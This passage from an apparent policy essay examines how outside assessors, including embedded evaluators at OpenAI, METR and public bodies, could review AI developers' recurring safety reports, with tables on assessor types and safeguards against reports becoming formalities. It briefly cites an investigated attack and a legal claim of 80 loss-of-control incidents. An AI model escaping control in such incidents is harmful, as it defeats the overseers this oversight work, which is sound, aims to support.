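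Other terms are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors have no access to the internal Slack messages in which employees discuss their work.

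OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the programme to the White House accord, which requires less than Altman pledged. The programme therefore probably satisfies the accord but not the pledge. It is less clear what the accord's other signatories have done.

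### Who could assess the report?

The embedded evaluators are only one of five plausible kinds of assessor:

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Staffing | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body that issues a binding assessment | Can demand information by law | Free of the developer's money, but open to political pressure | Would have to recruit scarce experts | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
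| Government AI institute | Mostly what developers agree to share | Same as a public body | Has technical staff | Usually advice only |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract or law provides | Weak if the client chooses and pays, or buys other services | Large firms can hire quickly | Can publish a bad finding |
| Reviewer chosen by the developer | The report and some private data | Depends on the selection rules | Mostly small non-profits | Can publish a bad finding, if the terms allow |
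| Embedded evaluator | Potentially the deepest | Depends on funding and on who controls interviews | Small teams for weeks or months | Same as a chosen reviewer |

As the table shows, embedded evaluators may come to see the most but can't stop a model, while a public body such as the EU's AI Office could stop one but may know much less about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

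Reviewers with their own evidence have an advantage over those who only read the report. METR agreed with the "very low" rating for automated research in the February Risk Report because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". EU drug assessors work mainly from the company's report, and an assessor of AI safety reports who did the same could reject a correct rating or accept a wrong one.

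Anthropic has written good rules for choosing reviewers for a full external review. They exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company, people with close personal ties to its staff, and teams that depend entirely on work for developers like Anthropic. But the full review is rarely compulsory, and according to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't requested one for the August report. Williams and Freund describe the result as Anthropic grading its own homework. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to use such organisations would help create them.

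Paid auditors, like those Illinois will require, are suited to narrower questions, such as whether a report came out on time and covered every model. Anthropic promises to commission a similar outside check about once a year to assess whether it followed its policy's main procedures.

Staffing may limit all five. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

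By a rough estimate, a public body that assessed the reports could be fairly small. Suppose 5 to 15 developers each send two reports a year, and each report needs a team the size of Apollo's, with six people working for four months, or two person-years. The body would then need 20 to 60 full-time assessors. If each model had its own reporting schedule and each developer sent 12 reports a year, it would need 120 to 360. Apollo's team covers only one kind of risk, so the real numbers could be higher, although assessors would work faster once they knew a company.

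If all 15 developers had the same lock point, readers could compare them easily, as they could in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But 15 reports at once would keep 90 people busy for four months and leave them with none to assess for the next two. Staggering the dates would require only 60 people. Drug regulators ran into this problem when they assigned more than half of the entries on their list to the same year.

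A sensible arrangement would give the decision to a public body and much of the inspection to evaluators like METR, who would report to it. Developers would pay a fee to the public body, which would choose and pay the evaluators, much as EMA collects fees and pays national authorities. Anthropic's own policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation.

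Governments may lack the expertise or the will to assess these reports. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", so the United States seems unlikely to create such a body soon. Governments can still act after incidents occur. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may contest that number. If the company had been required to file recurring reports with a table of incidents, a regulator could have questioned the count before the dispute reached court.

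### Choices that would make the report a formality

Drug reports show several ways in which a scheduled report can turn into paperwork, though the evidence doesn't cover every choice an AI regulator would face:

| What invites a formality | What would guard against it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Long reports full of unchanged material | Changes first, raw data on request | Drug evidence on length; argument that shorter reports get a better reading |
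| The same interval for every model | Intervals that depend on use, capability and open questions | Drug evidence that old products yield less; argument for the AI criteria |
| The company alone decides what is worth raising | Fixed dates, and an assessor who can demand a report | Some drug evidence, from the signal notices that the EU abolished |
| Nobody has to reply | A written answer by a set day | Weak drug evidence, from the Dutch files |
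| Concerns that never close | A stated test for closing each one | Drug evidence that assessors rarely closed a concern |
| The developer picks and pays the assessor | Fees paid to a public body that makes the choice | Argument |
| A bad finding has no consequence | Power to restrict a model | Argument |

The August Risk Report was 186 pages long. Mowshowitz complained about having to read it but found almost all of it meaningfully new. Length is therefore not yet a problem for Anthropic's reports, but it could become one by the fifth or sixth edition. Writing a separate report for each authority would also add pages. Williams and Freund think a Risk Report's contents are broadly consistent with what is expected in California and under the EU code, so one document with a few local additions might serve every authority.

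*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include giving companies time to fix findings before they are published. This is reasonable when publishing a weakness would help an attacker. But if the published report describes only the fixed version, readers won't learn how often outsiders find something the company missed. The report should list the finding along with the fix, and the delay should have a limit.

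Regulators could also collect evidence that the Dutch study of drug reports lacked. Assessors of AI reports could record who first found each problem in a report and whether the developer already knew about it. After two or three years, those records would show whether the assessors were finding anything new.
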